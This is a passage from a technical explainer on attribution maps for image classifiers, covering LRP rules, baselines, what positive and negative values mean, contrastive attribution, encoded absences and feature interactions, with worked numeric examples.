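The Rescale rule handles the smaller-of-two-inputs example poorly because it gives all the credit to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore propose a second rule, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative changes separately and comes closer to the Shapley value.

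Ancona and colleagues found in tests that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule usually approximated integrated gradients well. But it is not complete when a network multiplies two signals that both depend on the input, as in their example of a recurrent network for text. Attention in vision transformers also multiplies such signals, so the same caution applies there.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

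LRP starts with the logit and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it among the units of each layer until it reaches the pixels. The amount that a unit receives is its relevance. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total relevance to stay the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. Their basic rule divides the relevance Rⱼ of unit j in proportion to what each input contributed to it:

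Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ, where zⱼ = Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ.

Here aᵢ is the output of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit i to unit j.

The αβ rule divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions. It multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by −β, with α − β = 1 so that the total stays the same. (Some papers write the condition as α + β = 1, which makes β negative.)

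A single layer with inputs of 3 and 1 and weights of 1 and −1 is enough to compare the rules. The inputs contribute 3 and −1, so the output is 2, which is also the relevance to divide between them.

| Rule | First input | Second input | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 2 × 3/2 = 3 | 2 × (−1)/2 = −1 | 2 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 2 × 2 × 3/3 = 4 | −1 × 2 × 1/1 = −2 | 2 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 1 × 2 × 3/3 = 2 | 0 | 2 |

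The network and its output are the same in every row, so whether there is a negative part, and how large it is, depends only on the choice of rule. Conservation does not guarantee sensible signs either. Dividing the output among the inputs in proportion to the absolute values of their contributions would give 1.5 and 0.5, which also add up to 2, although the second input lowered the output. Bach and colleagues discuss a rule of this kind and acknowledge that their constraints allow many different solutions.

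*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) treats conservation as a fixed constraint and each rule as a choice of reference proportions. The basic rule uses the signed contributions (3 and −1 in the example), and the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 uses only the positive ones. Once we choose the proportions, there is exactly one way to pass the relevance back.

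Their analysis also shows that the αβ rule conserves relevance only at units with both positive and negative contributions. If both weights in the example were 1, the output would be 4, but the usual rule with α = 2 and β = 1 would assign 6 and 2, a total of 8. When there are no negative contributions, Gibaru and Nyiri restore conservation by dividing the relevance among the positive ones, which gives 3 and 1.

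*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass as a game in which two players trace paths from the output to the pixels. A negative weight passes the turn to the opponent, and a pixel's relevance is the amount that reaches it on one player's turns minus the amount that reaches it on the other's. A path's sign depends on whether it crosses an even or odd number of negative weights. With β = 0, paths through negative contributions are ignored, so a positive logit cannot produce negative relevance.

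### When LRP equals gradient times input

In a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule gives the same map as gradient times input. To see why, divide each unit's relevance by its output and call the result cⱼ = Rⱼ/aⱼ. An active ReLU passes its input on unchanged, so aⱼ = zⱼ, and the basic rule becomes

cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ.

Backpropagation computes gradients with the same formula. Inactive units drop out of both calculations, and both start from 1 at the logit. At the pixels, c is therefore the gradient, and a pixel's relevance is its value times its gradient. In the single-layer example, the gradient is (1, −1) and the inputs are (3, 1), which gives relevances of 3 and −1 again.

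If zⱼ includes the bias, the derivation still works, but some of the relevance goes to the bias, so the pixels' relevances no longer add up to the logit. With a bias of −1, the output in the example would be 1, and the basic rule would assign 3 and −1 to the inputs and −1 to the bias. Leaving the bias out of zⱼ divides the whole output between the inputs, as 1.5 and −0.5, but the map no longer equals gradient times input.

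The treatment of biases can also make a map depend on how someone wrote the network. Adapting an example by Sundararajan and colleagues, we can compute the same function of two non-negative inputs in two ways:

- Version A: ReLU(x₁ − 1 − x₂)
- Version B: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂)

For inputs of 3 and 1, with a baseline of zero where the method needs one, the values are as follows.

| Method | Version A | Version B |
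| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Basic LRP, bias left out | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Basic LRP, bias takes a share | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues consider it a defect if two networks with identical outputs get different maps. This objection is fair if the map is supposed to explain the function, but weaker if it is supposed to describe how a particular network computes its output.

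In real networks, the biases' share can be very large. Gibaru and Nyiri applied several rules to VGG-16 and 200 photographs. Biases absorbed an average of 92% of the logit under the basic rule, compared with 16% under the positive-only rule (α = 1, β = 0). They also blurred patches of each photograph in order of relevance to test whether the most relevant patches affected the output most. On their scale, where a random map scores about 0, the basic rule scored 0.05 and the positive-only rule 0.43. However, the positive-only rule ranked pixels almost identically for the two most likely classes, with a correlation of 1.00, compared with 0.76 for the basic rule. Its maps seem to show which parts of the image the network responds to, but not why one class beat another.

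Practitioners often combine rules for this reason. In the common recipe, described in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019), they use the basic rule near the output, usually with a small constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. They use the αβ rule for the convolutional layers and often a rule that spreads relevance evenly over the inputs for the first layer. Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that such combinations placed more of the relevance on the object and distinguished better between classes than a single rule did. Reporting only that LRP was used therefore omits much of what determines the map.

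### Which methods are complete

| Method | Do the values add up to the change in score? |
| --- | --- |
| Occlusion | Not in general |
| Gradient times input | In ReLU networks without biases, with a baseline of zero |
| Integrated gradients | Yes, apart from approximation error |
| Shapley values | Yes, even when estimated from a few orders |
| DeepLIFT | Yes, unless the network multiplies signals |
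| LRP | They add up to the logit itself, minus any share taken by biases and stabilising constants, if the rule conserves relevance |

Completeness constrains only the total. Ancona and colleagues considered a stronger requirement, that the values of any group of pixels should add up to the effect of removing that group. They proved that none of the methods they compared can meet it for groups of every size unless the model is linear. With the snow patches, it is impossible because each value would have to be 0 to match the effect of removing one patch, but the two values would have to add up to 10 to match the effect of removing both.

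Different methods therefore suit pixel groups of different sizes. Ancona and colleagues deleted pixels from an image of a handwritten zero in the order given by each map. The order from single-pixel occlusion lowered the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the order from integrated gradients had lowered it more.

### Choosing a baseline

Since every pixel must have some value, occlusion needs a colour for the patch, and Shapley values need content for regions not yet visible. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT need a whole reference image.

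Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black baseline for object recognition because a black image contains no objects and usually scores near zero for every class. A low score alone would not be enough, because someone could slightly alter a photograph of a microscope until its "elephant" score was zero. Using that photograph as the baseline could leave traces of the microscope in the map for "elephant".

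A black patch in the middle of a photograph adds a dark shape with sharp edges. The score may fall because the classifier was not trained on such images, rather than because the covered region was important. Other colours can also mislead. Dabkowski and Gal note that a green patch may suggest grass and raise the score of animals that often appear on it, such as giraffes. The outline of the removed area can matter too. They produced a mask that had an almost invisible effect on a photograph, yet the classifier no longer recognised the tabby cat in it.

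With a black baseline, integrated gradients, like gradient times input, gives black pixels zero attribution even when they are part of the object. This does little harm for white handwritten digits on black, because the black pixels are just empty background.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but Dabkowski and Gal warn that it leaves much of the evidence intact in scenes without fine detail, such as a seashore or mountains. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a version of occlusion that fills the patch with random pixel values, which avoids a uniform colour but adds a texture. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* mentions filling the gap with plausible content from a generative model. The result looks more natural, but the measured effect then depends on what the generative model produces,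 which may include the feature that was removed.

In the saturated network, changing the baseline can reduce every attribution to zero. Integrated gradients gives each input 0.5 when the baseline is 0 for both. With a baseline of 0.5 for both, the score is already 1 at the start of the path and never changes, so both inputs get zero.

Averaging over several baselines makes the attributions depend less on any one of them. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes two methods that do this, expected gradients (based on integrated gradients) and DeepSHAP (based on DeepLIFT). For the saturated network, averaging over the two baselines gives each input 0.25. The total of 0.5 is the score for the image minus the average score for the baselines. Someone still has to choose the collection of baselines, and Shrikumar and colleagues suggest starting by asking "what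 am I interested in measuring differences against?"

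## What positive and negative values mean

What positive and negative values mean in an attribution map depends on the method. Readers usually take positive values as evidence for the target class and negative values as evidence against it, but this is wrong for some methods, and for others it depends on the baseline and on which output the map explains. Papers also colour the values differently. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) shows positive values in red and negative ones in blue, while *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) does the opposite.

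### The sign in each method

Suppose the logit for "black cat" depends on the brightness x of a single pixel as 5 × (1 − x), where 0 is black and 1 is white. In a photograph with x = 0.2, the pixel is dark, as expected for a black cat, and the logit is 4. The slope is −5, so a plain gradient map with signs would give the pixel a negative value. This means that brightening the pixel would lower the logit, not that the pixel counts against "black cat".

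Integrated gradients multiplies the slope by the pixel's change from the baseline. For a pixel with a value of 0.2 and a slope of −5, a white baseline gives (0.2 − 1) × (−5) = +4, because the pixel is darker than white. A black baseline gives (0.2 − 0) × (−5) = −1, because the pixel is lighter than black. Occlusion with a white or a black patch gives the same two values.

| Method | Meaning of a negative value |
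| --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | A slightly higher pixel value would lower the score |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | The pixel's change from the baseline takes away from the score |
| Occlusion | Covering the region raises the score |
| Shapley values | Restoring the region lowers the score, on average over all orders |
| LRP | Depends on the rule, and some rules remove negative values |
| Grad-CAM | Does not occur, because the method sets negative totals to zero |

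For occlusion and Shapley values, the sign also depends on what else is in the picture, which is the subject of the next section.

Some negative values are too small to mean anything. In *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, Gu and Tresp (2019) removed parts of a photograph of two zebras and recorded how far the probability of "zebra" fell. The table gives the results for two convolutional networks. A negative value means the probability rose.

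| Part removed | ResNet | DenseNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head | −0.0002 | +0.0094 |
| One part of the body | +0.0010 | −0.0095 |
| Another part of the body | −0.0002 | −0.0068 |

The sign differs between the two networks for two of the three parts. These differences don't matter, because the remaining stripes were enough to keep both networks at least 97% confident throughout. But in a rescaled map, a value of −0.0095 can look like strong evidence that a zebra's body counts against "zebra".

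### Keeping, discarding or ignoring the sign

Researchers disagree about what to do with negative values. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM discard them. Grad-CAM does so because they might belong to other classes. The first gradient maps of deep networks used absolute values, and other methods keep the sign.

Huang and Liu (2024), in *Guided AbsoluteGrad*, argue that the size of a gradient matters whether it is positive or negative. They tested versions of five gradient-based methods, including SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, that used only the positive values, only the negative values or the absolute values. In an insertion test, they restored pixels to an empty image in the order given by the map, so a good map raises the target-class score quickly. In a deletion test, they removed pixels in the same order, so a good map lowers the score quickly. The table shows the average results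 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, relative to the unmodified methods.

| Values used | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive only | 1.05 | 0.94 |
| Negative only | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| Absolute | 1.11 | 1.05 |

Maps made only from negative values did almost as well as the originals on insertion. This makes sense for raw gradients, since the black cat's dark pixels have negative slopes and a white cat's bright pixels have positive ones. Absolute values did best on insertion but worse than the originals on deletion, so no single treatment was best on both tests.

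*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also found that plain gradient methods did consistently better with absolute values. For methods such as integrated gradients, it kept the sign to preserve their axioms. Taking absolute values would break completeness, since attributions of 3 and −1 add up to 2 but their absolute values add up to 4.

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, compared keeping the sign of attribution values, setting negative values to zero and taking absolute values. They trained small networks on logical formulas built from AND, OR and XOR, and added inputs that had no effect on the answer. Because they knew the formula, they could check whether every input needed for an answer scored higher than all the irrelevant ones. For each of the 14 methods they tested, they picked the best of these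 three treatments.

| Best treatment | Methods |
| --- | --- |
| Keep the sign | Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, SHAP-IQ, attention weights, three versions of LRP for transformers |
| Set negative values to zero | Standard LRP, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP, feature permutation |
| Take absolute values | Integrated gradients, DeconvNet, Guided Grad-CAM |

The best way to treat positive and negative values differs even between closely related methods. It differs between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, although DeepLIFT often approximates integrated gradients, and between KernelSHAP and SHAP-IQ, although both build on Shapley values. Even with the best treatment, the maps were unreliable. Among networks that had learned their formula perfectly, integrated gradients scored a needed input below an irrelevant one in 25% of cases, and Grad-CAM++ did so in 53%.

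These were short sequences of logical values rather than images, and Schwenke and Atzmueller expect XOR, which was hard for every method, to be rare in photographs. Their test also measures only whether a map finds the relevant inputs. If absolute values work best, inputs with strongly negative values tend to be relevant, but they could either support or oppose the class.

### Logits and probabilities

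A value's sign also depends on which output the map explains. Suppose a patch of fur adds 2 to the cat logit and 3 to the dog logit. A map of the cat logit gives the patch +2, while a map of the cat logit minus the dog logit gives it 2 − 3 = −1. If these are the only two classes and both logits would be 0 without the patch, the patch lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.50 to 0.27.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the general relationship. The probability of class c responds to the logits z as follows:

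∂p_c/∂z_c = p_c(1 − p_c), and ∂p_c/∂z_i = −p_c p_i for every other class i.

For a feature x that affects several logits at once, these terms combine into

∂p_c/∂x = p_c × (∂z_c/∂x − Σᵢ pᵢ ∂zᵢ/∂x).

The sum is the average slope of all the logits, weighted by class probability. A feature therefore raises the probability of "cat" only if the cat logit's slope is greater than this average.

Suppose the logit slopes for a patch are 2 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for ship. If the probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the probability-weighted average slope is 2.4, and the slope of the cat probability is 0.3 × (2 − 2.4) = −0.12. If the probabilities of dog and ship are swapped, the average is 0.9 and the slope of the cat probability is +0.33. The patch has the same effect on the logits in both cases, but it makes a cat easier to tell from a ship and harder to tell from a dog.

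A feature that raises every logit equally has no effect on the probabilities. This is a problem for maps of a single logit, because adding the same function of the image to every logit could completely change each logit's gradient without changing any prediction. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) concludes that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". This is mathematically correct, but logit gradients are often informative in practice, and the same paper also examines why.

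As described earlier, probabilities have fading gradients and mix evidence for the target class with evidence for its rivals. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) gives an example in which a part of a picture with cat features gets a low value for "dog" because the probabilities have to add up to one. This can happen even if the network has no connection through which cat features lower the dog logit.

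Studies disagree on whether to compute attributions from logits or probabilities. Lerma and Lucas suggest logits for methods with vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, and probabilities for methods that average along a path, such as integrated gradients. But *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* found that Grad-CAM and its relatives did better with probabilities, and path methods did better with logits. Lerma and Lucas argue mainly from theory, so the benchmark is better evidence of what happens in practice, at least on its own tests.

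Many users may not realise that they are choosing between explaining the logit and explaining the probability. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, point out that classifiers written in PyTorch, a common programming library, usually leave out the softmax step. Standard tools therefore often explain the logit, even when the method's inventors meant it to explain the probability.

### Contrastive attribution

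Contrastive attribution explains why the classifier chose one class over another. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) phrases the question as "Why P, rather than Q?" The simplest method subtracts the map for Q from the map for P.

In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) found that their LRP maps hardly changed with the target class. Even a map for ten randomly chosen classes looked almost identical to the map for the top prediction. They therefore computed a second map for the opposite of the target class, such as "non-zebra", by sharing the same score among all the other classes. Subtracting this from the target's map cancelled what the two had in common. They then set negative values to zero, so the final map shows what favours the class but not what counts against it.

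When there are many classes, a patch's value depends on how much weight each competing class gets. Wang and Wang compare three ways to set these weights, which give different values to the patch with slopes of 2 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for ship. The probabilities are again 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.

| Output explained | Calculation | Value for "cat" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat logit | 2 | +2 |
| Cat against the average rival | 2 − (3 + 0)/2 | +0.5 |
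| Cat against the strongest rival | 2 − 3 | −1 |
| Cat against rivals weighted by probability | 2 − (0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 0)/0.7 | −0.57 |

Wang and Wang recommend the weighted version. The average counts hundreds of implausible classes as heavily as the serious rivals, and using only the strongest rival leaves out all the others. For gradient methods, the weighted version is also proportional to the map of the probability. In the example, −0.57 × 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.12, which is the slope from the softmax formula. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a similar result for Grad-CAM before the step that removes negative values. Users can therefore get the weighted version without special software by explaining the probability instead of the logit.

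Wang and Wang illustrate the difference with a photograph of a black-footed albatross. Their network gave "albatross" a probability of 0.221 and "northern fulmar", a similar seabird, 0.731. They made an ordinary Grad-CAM map and a weighted contrastive one, keeping the negative values in both. They then blurred every region that each map marked as negative for "albatross", which should have raised the probability of "albatross". It fell to 0.013 with the ordinary map but rose to 0.835 with the weighted contrastive map.

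In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiment on many bird photographs with two plausible classes. On average, the second most likely class had a 0.288 share of the top two classes' combined probability. The researchers then blurred everything except the regions with positive or negative values for the second class.

| Regions kept | Ordinary Grad-CAM | Contrastive Grad-CAM |
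| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive for the second class | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Negative for the second class | 0.402 | 0.199 |

With ordinary maps, keeping only the regions marked as evidence against the second class raised that class's share from 0.288 to 0.402. Some of this rise may come from the blurring, which could push any two classes towards equal shares. With contrastive maps, the share moved in the expected direction both times, so their signs showed much more reliably which of the two classes a region favoured.

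However, Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce the look of the original heatmaps. Wang and Wang had reported that ordinary maps have much larger positive areas than negative ones, but the ordinary Grad-CAM maps had larger negative areas in every image that Eriksson and colleagues displayed. They suspect that the two teams drew the maps differently. If so, readers can infer little about the balance of evidence from the amount of red and blue in a published heatmap.

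Subtraction also hides features that the classes share. If a network recognises both seabirds by their hooked bills, a contrastive map may leave out the bill even though the bill is why both classes score highly. Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025) try to keep some shared features in *Now you see me!*. They compare several classes at each pixel and remove only the pixels where the target class has little or no advantage over the average. In a test with four photographs in a grid, this raised the share of Grad-CAM's map that fell in the correct photograph from 0.72 to 0.91 for ResNet-50.

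### Evidence from what is missing

A two-class classifier can work by recognising only one class and assigning everything else to the other. *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification* (2021) found networks that relied mainly on one class's features. Maps for the other class still highlighted the object and seemed valid, but a removal test did not confirm that the highlighted regions mattered.

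Hesse and colleagues call this kind of evidence an *encoded absence*. A unit in the network encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation:

activation(image with the concept) < activation(image without it), with everything else the same.

If a unit has a source of positive activation and a negative connection from whatever detects a concept, it is most active when that concept is missing. For example, a network could recognise an Irish setter partly by the absence of a snout typical of other breeds. This can happen in a logit, before softmax is applied, so it is different from the competition between classes that softmax creates.

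The definition assumes that someone can add or remove the concept without changing anything else. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible in a natural photograph, because removing an object means filling the space with something else.

Their simplest trained example is a network that decides whether an image contains a green pixel. Every image has 8 to 12 pixels in shades of red and blue on a black background, and half of them also have one green pixel. On images without a green pixel, the logit for "no green" averaged 0.22. It fell to −0.11 when Hesse and colleagues added one. For an image with ten red or blue pixels, a simplified formula gives the same numbers:

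logit for "no green" = 0.022 × (red or blue pixels) − 0.33 × (green pixels).

With a black baseline, the integrated gradients map for "no green" on an image of that class gives each of the ten red or blue pixels 0.022 and every black pixel zero. The values add up to 0.22, so the map is complete, but it highlights only pixels that are equally common in both classes. The map can't show the evidence that separates the classes, because that evidence is a green pixel's absence from the image. Contrastive attribution has the same limitation because it compares maps of different classes on the same image. A baseline with a green pixel would reveal the effect, but you would have to know beforehand to include that pixel.

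To address this, Hesse and colleagues compute the map for a class on images of other classes, which they call *non-target attribution*. On an image with a green pixel, the map for "no green" gives that pixel −0.33 in the simplified formula and also a negative value in the trained network.

In the same analysis, red and blue pixels lowered the logit for "green", although they carried no information about the class. A negative value therefore does not mean that a feature is evidence for another class. A later section covers other uninformative features that get negative weights.

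Hesse and colleagues also warn that attribution maps are noisy, so a negative value does not prove that a network encodes an absence. As a second check, they recommend searching for the images or patches that activate a unit least. This check assumes that each unit corresponds to a recognisable concept, which is not always true. When the activation function allows large negative outputs, it can also be unclear whether a low activation represents a concept's absence or presence.

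### Inserting patches into photographs

To look for encoded absences in ordinary ImageNet classifiers, Hesse and colleagues took each unit in a late layer and found the 100 photographs that activated it most. They then pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each photograph and measured the average activation again. The patches were either random or the ones that activated the unit most or least.

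| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, the least activating patches lowered the average from 2.98 to 0.94, compared with 2.68 for random patches. The effect was significant for all 512 units in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in ViT-B/16. (For ViT-B/16, Hesse and colleagues measured the lowest activation at any position, because the class token hardly reacted to the patches.)

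They conclude that encoded absences are a systematic property of image classifiers. I think the counts partly reflect how easy the definition is to meet. In VGG19 and ResNet-50, a unit's activation is an average over positions, so inserting a patch chosen for its low activation will nearly always lower the average, and even an untrained unit would probably meet the definition.

Hesse and colleagues' test of the network's predictions is more informative. For each photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, they found the most important late unit and pasted its eight least activating patches along the border. The prediction changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing another animal also adds evidence for that animal. When they prevented any unit's activation from rising, so that the patches could only suppress, the prediction changed in 8.2% of cases,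 compared with 3.5% for random patches. So suppression affects predictions, but it accounts for only a small part of the 84%. They used only one unit per photograph, so the full effect of suppression could be larger.

Applying non-target attribution to all 1,000 ImageNet classes would require an enormous number of maps, so Hesse and colleagues computed them only for images that contained a unit's least activating patches. Total negative attribution averaged 178 for these images and 112 for random ones, which means that much of it was present even without selecting images.

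### Skin lesions and coloured patches

In ISIC, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, colourful patches often appear beside benign lesions. A network can learn to predict "benign" from the patch instead of the lesion. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this bias by adding an artificial patch to every benign training image and to none of the malignant ones.

They then trained three versions of a network. The first had no correction. The second had an existing correction, which penalises the network during training if the map for "benign" has large values inside the patch. The third also penalised large values inside the patch in the map for "malignant", computed on the same benign images. This addition, called non-target attribution, roughly doubled the computation needed for training.

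The table shows the average accuracy on three sets of test images: one with the same bias as in training, one with no patches, and one with the bias reversed, so that only malignant lesions had a patch. Half of the lesions were malignant, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Correction | Same bias | No patches | Reversed bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Presence of the patch | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
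| Presence and absence | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

The existing correction seems to work well if we test only on images without patches. But under reversed bias, the network recognised only 17% of malignant lesions. It had largely stopped treating a patch as evidence for "benign" but still treated the lack of one as evidence for "malignant". Maps for "benign" could not reveal this, whereas maps for "malignant" on benign images had negative values in the patch. Penalising the patch's values in both kinds of map raised accuracy under reversed bias from 0.41 to 0.59 and the share of malignant lesions recognised from 17% to 43%.

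The results under reversed bias do not support Hesse and colleagues' claim that their strategy successfully removes the bias. They base the claim on the network's accuracy without patches, which matches the 0.81 of a network trained on unbiased images. A network that ignored the patch would score about the same with or without it, but this one's accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.59 under reversed bias, and it still missed most malignant lesions that had a patch.

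The benefit also varied between experiments. When only half of the training images had the bias, adding the second penalty raised the accuracy under reversed bias from 0.46 to 0.64. With the original bias and a ViT-B/16, adding the penalty raised this accuracy only from 0.56 to 0.60.

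## Why the same object gets different values in different contexts

An attribution method can give a stove a value of 4 in one picture and 1 in another, even if the stove's pixels and the classifier are the same in both. This happens when a feature's effect on the score depends on what else is visible, which researchers call *interaction*. Real classifiers depend on context in this way. For example, *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that object recognition gets steadily worse as the background becomes less related in meaning to the object. An attribution map gives each region only one number, so it can't show how the region's effect varies with its surroundings.

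### A stove with and without a fire

Suppose a classifier computes its "stove" logit from two features, the stove's frame (a) and the fire inside it (b). Each feature is 1 if it is visible and 0 if it is not:

S = 4a + 2b − 3ab.

The frame alone scores 4, the fire alone scores 2, and both together score 3. The fire therefore raises the score by 2 when the frame is hidden, but lowers it by 1 when the frame is visible. The interaction is the joint effect minus the two separate effects, which is 3 − 4 − 2 = −3.

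When a picture shows both the frame and the fire, occlusion gives the frame 3 − 2 = 1 and the fire 3 − 4 = −1. Gradient times input gives the same values, because the slopes are 4 − 3b for the frame and 2 − 3a for the fire. The Shapley value averages what each feature adds over the two orders in which we can restore them. The frame adds 4 if restored first and 1 if restored second, so it gets 2.5. The fire adds 2 or −1, so it gets 0.5. Integrated gradients fades both features in together from an empty baseline and averages the slopes along the way, which also gives 2.5 and 0.5.

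| Visible in the picture | Method | Frame | Fire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frame and fire | Occlusion | 1 | −1 |
| Frame and fire | Gradient times input | 1 | −1 |
| Frame and fire | Shapley values | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Frame and fire | Integrated gradients, empty baseline | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Frame and fire | Integrated gradients, baseline with the frame | 0 | −1 |
| Frame only | All four methods, empty baseline | 4 | 0 |

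The frame's pixels and the formula are the same in every row, yet the frame's value ranges from 0 to 4. All of these values are correct. Covering the frame in the full picture would lower the score by 1. Its share of the 3 points, averaged over both orders, is 2.5. By itself, the frame is worth 4. It gets 0 when the baseline already contains it, because the frame then doesn't change.

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) name three of these quantities in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*. A *pure* effect is what a feature contributes when everything else is absent (4 for the frame and 2 for the fire). A *full* effect is what it contributes when everything else is present (1 for the frame and −1 for the fire). Shapley values are *partial* effects, which in this example lie between the pure and full effects. Fumagalli and colleagues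 advise users to decide how much interaction an explanation should include before choosing a method.

They also found that the sign changed in a trained language model that rates the mood of film reviews. In the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", the word "but" had a negative pure effect and a positive Shapley value. It raised the rating only in combination with other words, especially "bad" and "enjoyable".

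### How the methods divide an interaction

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) proves that the values from fourteen methods are all weighted sums of independent effects and interactions. The proof assumes a smooth network, so for ReLU networks it covers only a close approximation. In the stove example, the independent effects are 4 and 2, and the interaction is −3. Occlusion assigns the full −3 to each feature, so its values add up to 0 instead of 3. Shapley values split an interaction equally among the features involved, so the frame and the fire lose 1.5 each.

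Integrated gradients divides an interaction among features in proportion to their powers in the formula. In the product ab, both features have power 1, so they get equal shares, as they do with Shapley values. Changing the interaction to −3a²b would not change the score for any combination of visible and hidden features, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, so occlusion and Shapley values would stay the same. But integrated gradients would subtract 2 from the frame's value and 1 from the fire's, leaving 2 and 1 instead of 2.5 and 0.5. The results differ because only integrated gradients uses the half-faded pictures along the path.

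Interactions can also be positive. In an example from Deng and colleagues, a "study room" score gets 3 points for a book and another 2 if a desk, a lamp and the book are all present. Occlusion gives the book 5 in the complete room but 3 if the lamp is missing. The book's Shapley value in the complete room is 3.67, which is its own 3 points plus a third of the extra 2.

Deng and colleagues argue that a faithful method should distribute each interaction exactly once, among the features that take part in it. Shapley values, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule do this, but occlusion does not. This requirement is reasonable for a map meant to divide the score among features, but it is a poor reason to reject occlusion, which measures the effect of removing a region.

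Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, criticise how Shapley values share a score among features. If the score is the product of several independent features that each average zero, every feature gets the same Shapley value, however large or small the feature's own value is. They also doubt that averaging over all possible comparisons makes sense, because people usually care about some comparisons more than others. A Shapley value is also a poor guide to action, since the effect of changing one feature in the actual input is only one of the many effects in the average. For example, the fire's Shapley value is +0.5, but removing the fire would raise the score from 3 to 4.

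This objection applies more to how people use Shapley values than to the values themselves. *MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about correlated features, for which different versions of the Shapley value disagree because they measure different quantities.

Redundant features interact too. In the earlier example of two snow patches, either of which is enough for a "wolf" logit of 10, the interaction is 10 − 10 − 10 = −10. Gu and Tresp suspect that redundancy explains why a variant of occlusion marked the grass around a tiger as relevant to "tiger". Covering part of the tiger hardly changed the score, so even a small drop from covering grass stood out. Their own method avoids the redundancy by removing the context. It enlarges each patch to fill the whole input and classifies it separately. They warn that the method does not suit networks trained on centred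 objects such as handwritten digits.

### Reporting interactions directly

One solution is to report the interactions as well. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) replaces the list of Shapley values with a matrix that splits each interaction equally between its two features. The matrix for the stove is as follows.

| | Frame | Fire | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frame | 4 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Fire | −1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

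The totals are the ordinary Shapley values, and the matrix shows that the fire's 0.5 combines a positive effect of its own with a negative interaction.

Interactions are much harder to measure in images. A coarse grid of 7 by 7 patches has 1,176 pairs, and about 563 trillion possible groups of patches could interact. *H-Sets* (2026) describes one game-theoretic score for such groups as impractical at image scale. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024) points out that interactions also depend on the colour that fills the hidden regions, so the choice of baseline affects them as it does ordinary attributions.

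### Contextual distractors

Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, study regions that behave like the fire. Let v(T) be the target-class logit when only the regions in T are visible. The effect of adding a region D to T is

Δ(T) = v(T with D) − v(T).

A region D is a *contextual distractor* for a class if adding it to the rest of the image lowers that class's logit, even if the predicted label stays the same. The fire is a contextual distractor for "stove" because adding it to the frame lowers the score by 1. A region can be a distractor for one class and good evidence for another.

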